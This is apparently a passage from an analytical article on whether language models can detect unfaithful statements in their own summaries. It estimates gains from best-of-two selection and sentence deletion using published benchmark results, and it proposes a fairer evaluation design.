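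The gap looks even smaller when measured by win rate. If summaries are simply faithful or unfaithful and ties count as half a win, the win rate is ½ plus half the gain. With the 95% writer, a perfect detector would win only 52.4% of comparisons. In OpenAI's 2022 study, labellers compared overall quality, which leaves far fewer ties.

The formula assumes that the two summaries are independent, but a confusing article is likely to mislead the writer twice. If a writer is faithful 90% of the time on half the articles and 50% of the time on the rest, it averages 70%, and using a perfect detector to choose between two summaries adds 17 points instead of the 21 given by the formula. If the writer always succeeds on some articles and always fails on the others, choosing between its summaries adds nothing.

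Wan and colleagues measured something close to *a*. They showed models several summaries of the same interview or council meeting, and annotators had judged only one of them faithful. In the smallest sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the faithful summary 85% of the time for interviews and 78% for meetings, compared with 73% and 62.5% for GPT-4o. The paper is inconsistent about whether these sets held two summaries or three. If they held three, guessing would score 33% rather than 50%, so the same results would imply higher values of *a*. However, the summaries came from five different systems, so a model could have done well by recognising the best system's output.

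### Putting the two scores on one scale

In VeriGray, about 94% of the sentences GPT-5 wrote were not plainly unfaithful, and its balanced accuracy as a detector was 82.5%. Only the first figure depends on how often errors occur. A detector that, like GPT-5, flagged 71% of unfaithful sentences and accepted 94% of the rest would be right about 92.6% of the time on GPT-5's own sentences (0.06 × 71% + 0.94 × 94%). It would be right 86.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B's sentences, 32% of which were unfaithful. As with ChatGPT's two scores on SummEdits, the gap between GPT-5's writing and detection scores doesn't show which task is easier.

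The best-of-two formula offers a better way to combine them. Suppose a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts and picks at random when both summaries get the same one. If it flags a share *s* of unfaithful summaries and a share *f* of faithful ones, and its two verdicts are independent, then:

*a* = *s*(1 − *f*) + ½[*sf* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)] = ½(*s* + 1 − *f*)

That is the definition of balanced accuracy, so we can put 82.5% into the formula as *a*. If GPT-5 wrote two versions of each sentence and chose between them, the gain would be 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 × 0.325, or about 3.7 points, which would raise the share of acceptable sentences from 94% to 97.7%. A detector that scores 11.5 points lower than the writer would remove about 60% of the writer's errors.

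By the earlier estimates, 73% of whole five-sentence summaries are faithful and balanced accuracy on them is 76%, so the gain is about 10 points. The model and its error rates are the same, so the size of the gain depends heavily on whether researchers count sentences or summaries.

These estimates are probably too high, because a detector can also raise its balanced accuracy by telling difficult sources from easy ones, as Saunders and colleagues pointed out.

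### Flagging and deleting sentences

A detector can also delete sentences instead of choosing between drafts. As estimated earlier, GPT-5 would flag about 43 of the 60 unfaithful sentences in every 1,000 it wrote if it performed as well as it did in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. If the doubtful sentences count as faithful, it would also wrongly flag 6% of the other 940, or about 56:

share of flags that are right: 43 / 99 ≈ 43%

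unfaithful share after deletion: 17 / 901 ≈ 1.9%

Most of the warnings would be wrong, but deleting the flagged sentences would cut the error rate from 6% to about 1.9%. If errors are independent, the share of five-sentence summaries with an error would fall from 27% to about 8%. It would also remove 56 good sentences, some of which may contain the main news.

In VeriGray itself, 70% of GPT-5's warnings were right. The figure falls to 43% here only because GPT-5 makes fewer errors than the average writer in the benchmark. A detector therefore seems less reliable as the writer improves, even if its ability to detect errors stays the same.

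All of this assumes that GPT-5 finds its own errors as easily as other models' errors. The next table shows what happens if it doesn't.

| Own errors caught | Flags that are right | Unfaithful share after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 43% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 18% | 5.2% |
| 6% | 6% | 6.0% |

In the last row, the detector flags unfaithful sentences no more often than faithful ones, so deletion only makes the summaries shorter.

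### Are a model's own errors harder for it to find?

Most of the evidence concerns whether models favour their own writing, which varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias separately for several criteria. Mistral Large overrated its own writing more on faithfulness than on other criteria, while Llama 3 8B scored its own faithfulness much too harshly. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* compared models' scores for their own summaries with other evaluators' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries too generously, and Llama 3.1 70B scored its own too harshly.

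A newer study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that both wrote and judged summaries. The largest biases appeared in ratings of other models' summaries. For example, GPT-4o-mini rated summaries by Qwen3-235B 13 to 16 points above the consensus.

A model can favour its own summaries and still detect their errors. If it rates all of them one point too high, it will accept too many but still rank them correctly. This bias would harm the deletion method but not best-of-two.

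*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models to write more faithful summaries, then used each model's internal activity to detect errors. They trained the detectors on labelled summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and tested them on further summaries from those models and on 100 summaries by the Qwen model itself.

| Model size (parameters) | Own summaries that were flawed | F1 on own summaries | F1 from flagging everything | Own flawed summaries caught | Other models' flawed summaries caught |
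|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 72% | 75% |
| 1.5 billion | 52 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 79% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 31 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 68% | 77% |

Lakara and colleagues concluded from the falling F1 that errors by more faithful models are harder to detect, even for the models that made them. But F1 tends to fall when flawed summaries become rarer. The smallest model's detector did worse than flagging every summary, while the largest model's did better. Balanced accuracy, calculated from their figures, was about 78%, 61% and 67%, so it did not fall steadily.

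The last two columns give some support to the assumption about GPT-5. The detectors caught the models' own errors about as often as other models' errors, and the largest difference, nine points, is about three summaries. The comparison is rough because people labelled the other models' summaries, while GPT-4o labelled the Qwen models' own. The detectors were also trained classifiers, so the result may not apply to a model that simply gives a verdict.

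Wan and colleagues found a hint that copies of a model tend to miss the same errors. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o discussed whether sentences were faithful, their balanced accuracy was 74.3% on interviews and 80.2% on meetings, compared with 72.7% and 77.7% for Claude alone. Two copies of Claude did slightly worse than one. These differences are small enough to be chance, but we would expect them if a different model catches some errors that Claude can't.

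### Different tests for writers and detectors

Even when the scores are comparable, the comparison is unfair if the writer and the detector are tested on different material. GPT-4o wrote unfaithful summaries of 10% of the RAGTruth articles and 40% of the deliberately difficult FaithBench passages. As a detector, it had a balanced accuracy of 85.1% on RAGTruth and 62.5% on FaithBench. The table applies the best-of-two formula to each combination of these writing and detection results.

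| Writing rate from | Detection score from | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | RAGTruth | 6.3 |
| FaithBench | FaithBench | 6.0 |
| RAGTruth | FaithBench | 2.3 |
| FaithBench | RAGTruth | 16.8 |

When the writer and detector are measured on the same kind of source, the gain from detection is about the same on easy and hard material, because summaries of hard passages contain more errors to remove but those errors are harder to detect. Measuring the writer on ordinary articles and the detector on hard passages cuts the estimated gain by nearly two-thirds. The reverse mismatch makes the estimate far too high.

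Planted errors, such as those in SummEdits, create a similar mismatch if writers rarely make such errors by accident. VeriGray may instead make detection look easier, because its main test leaves out doubtful sentences and includes weak writers, whose mistakes may be more obvious than GPT-5's.

### Detectors that improve writers

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using the detector on real drafts and measuring how much the summaries improve. The table gives results from three methods, scored by MiniCheck, a small detector that estimates how much of a summary the source supports. The last column is the share of the shortfall from a perfect score that each method removed.

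| Use of the detector | Writer or texts | Before | After | Gain in points | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting sentences | Llama 3 8B, groups of news articles | 60.5% | 83.2% | 22.7 | 57% |
| Selecting sentences | Llama 3 8B, single articles | 76.0% | 87.6% | 11.6 | 48% |
| Selecting sentences | BART, single articles | 95.0% | 97.7% | 2.8 | 55% |
| Steering each word | Llama 1B, BBC articles | 66.7% | 74.8% | 8.1 | 24% |
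| Steering each word | Llama 3B, BBC articles | 76.2% | 82.4% | 6.2 | 26% |
| Steering each word | Llama 8B, BBC articles | 81.5% | 87.0% | 5.5 | 30% |
| Correcting drafts | Interviews | 74.4% | 82.4% | 8.0 | 31% |
| Correcting drafts | Council meetings | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.3 | 30% |
| Correcting drafts | Chatbot conversations | 77.6% | 81.5% | 3.9 | 17% |

For selecting and steering, the gain shrinks as the original summaries improve, but the share of the shortfall removed stays fairly steady. Someone who looked only at the gains might think detectors stop working for good writers.

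*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) reports the selection results. The method generates several draft summaries, splits them into sentences, and selects sentences that are supported, relevant and not repetitive. It works partly because supported facts tend to recur across drafts while invented ones vary. It can't restore a fact that every draft left out.

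Word overlap with human-written summaries fell, possibly because coverage suffered, but people who compared 100 pairs of news summaries preferred the selected version in 61 and the ordinary one in 26. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the selected versions 0.63 points higher for relevance, 0.43 higher for consistency, and slightly lower for coherence. The researchers warn that the automatic scores may have risen partly because similar detectors selected the sentences and graded the result, which makes the human ratings important.

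Detectors also miss much of the possible improvement. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), using a detector to choose among BART's drafts raised an automatic factuality score from 85.5 to 88.0. The best possible choices would have raised it to 94.9.

Steering adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. In one example from *PrefixNLI*, the model is about to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", a name the source doesn't support. A one-billion-parameter detector estimates the probability *q* that the source supports the text so far with that word added. If *q* is below ½, the method lowers the model's score for the word by adding a multiple of log(*q* / (1 − *q*)), which is negative. The model then writes "Nicky", the correct name. Steering hardly changed fluency or word overlap, but the researchers did not measure coverage directly.

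In Wan and colleagues' method, GPT-4o and Claude correct finished drafts by detecting unfaithful sentences, explaining what is wrong, and rewriting the summary. Detection and explanation seem to matter, because asking GPT-4o to improve a summary without these steps lowered the score from 82.1% to 76.9% on meetings and from 77.6% to 75.8% on chatbot conversations. The researchers did not measure coverage.

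In *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025), two correction methods that used only a faithfulness detector raised the summaries' faithfulness scores from 78.0 to 80.8 and 81.2, but lowered coverage from 46.4 to 43.8 and 42.8. This can happen when a model deletes a whole sentence to fix a small mistake. The paper's own method, which also received feedback on missing facts and unnecessary details, raised faithfulness to 82.7 and coverage to 60.0.

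Detecting unfaithful sentences accounted for only part of the improvement in faithfulness. In a simpler version of the method, faithfulness rose by 2.7 points with feedback about unfaithful sentences alone and by 2.4 points with feedback about missing facts alone. Rewriting a summary with the source at hand may fix some errors even if a detector hasn't pointed them out.

Training can make the improvement permanent. *TrueBrief* trained models to prefer good summaries to versions with planted errors, so it needed no detector to tell them apart. Faithfulness, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for the smallest model and from 0.95 to 0.96 for the largest, which had seven billion parameters. Coverage rose for both too. But the largest model also reached 0.96 when trained only to imitate the good summaries, so the flawed versions gave it no measurable benefit.

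### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments measures how well an ordinary model detects the errors in its own summaries of ordinary sources. A fair test would go roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose the sources before running any detector on them, so that they don't select for difficulty.
2. A model writes at least two summaries of each source, with a clear rule about whether it may add outside knowledge.
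3. People label every statement without seeing a model's verdict, and label outside-knowledge statements separately.
4. The same model judges each summary in a new conversation under the same rule, and chooses between summaries of the same source.
5. It also judges another model's summaries of those sources, which would show whether its own errors are harder to find.

Saunders and colleagues' design comes closest, since one model wrote and judged summaries of the same texts, but they counted every kind of flaw.

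The results should include the gain, *p*, *a* and the coverage of the chosen summaries. A gain of two points means the detector picked correctly 71% of the time if 95% of the summaries were faithful, but 55% of the time if 70% were.

Such a test would require a lot of human checking. If a writer is faithful 95% of the time, fewer than one in ten pairs will contain one faithful summary and one unfaithful one. Getting 200 such pairs, enough to estimate *a* to within about six points, would take around 2,100 sources. People would have to check 4,200 summaries, ten times as many as VeriGray contains. Planting errors or selecting difficult passages is much less work, which probably explains why most benchmarks do one or the other.
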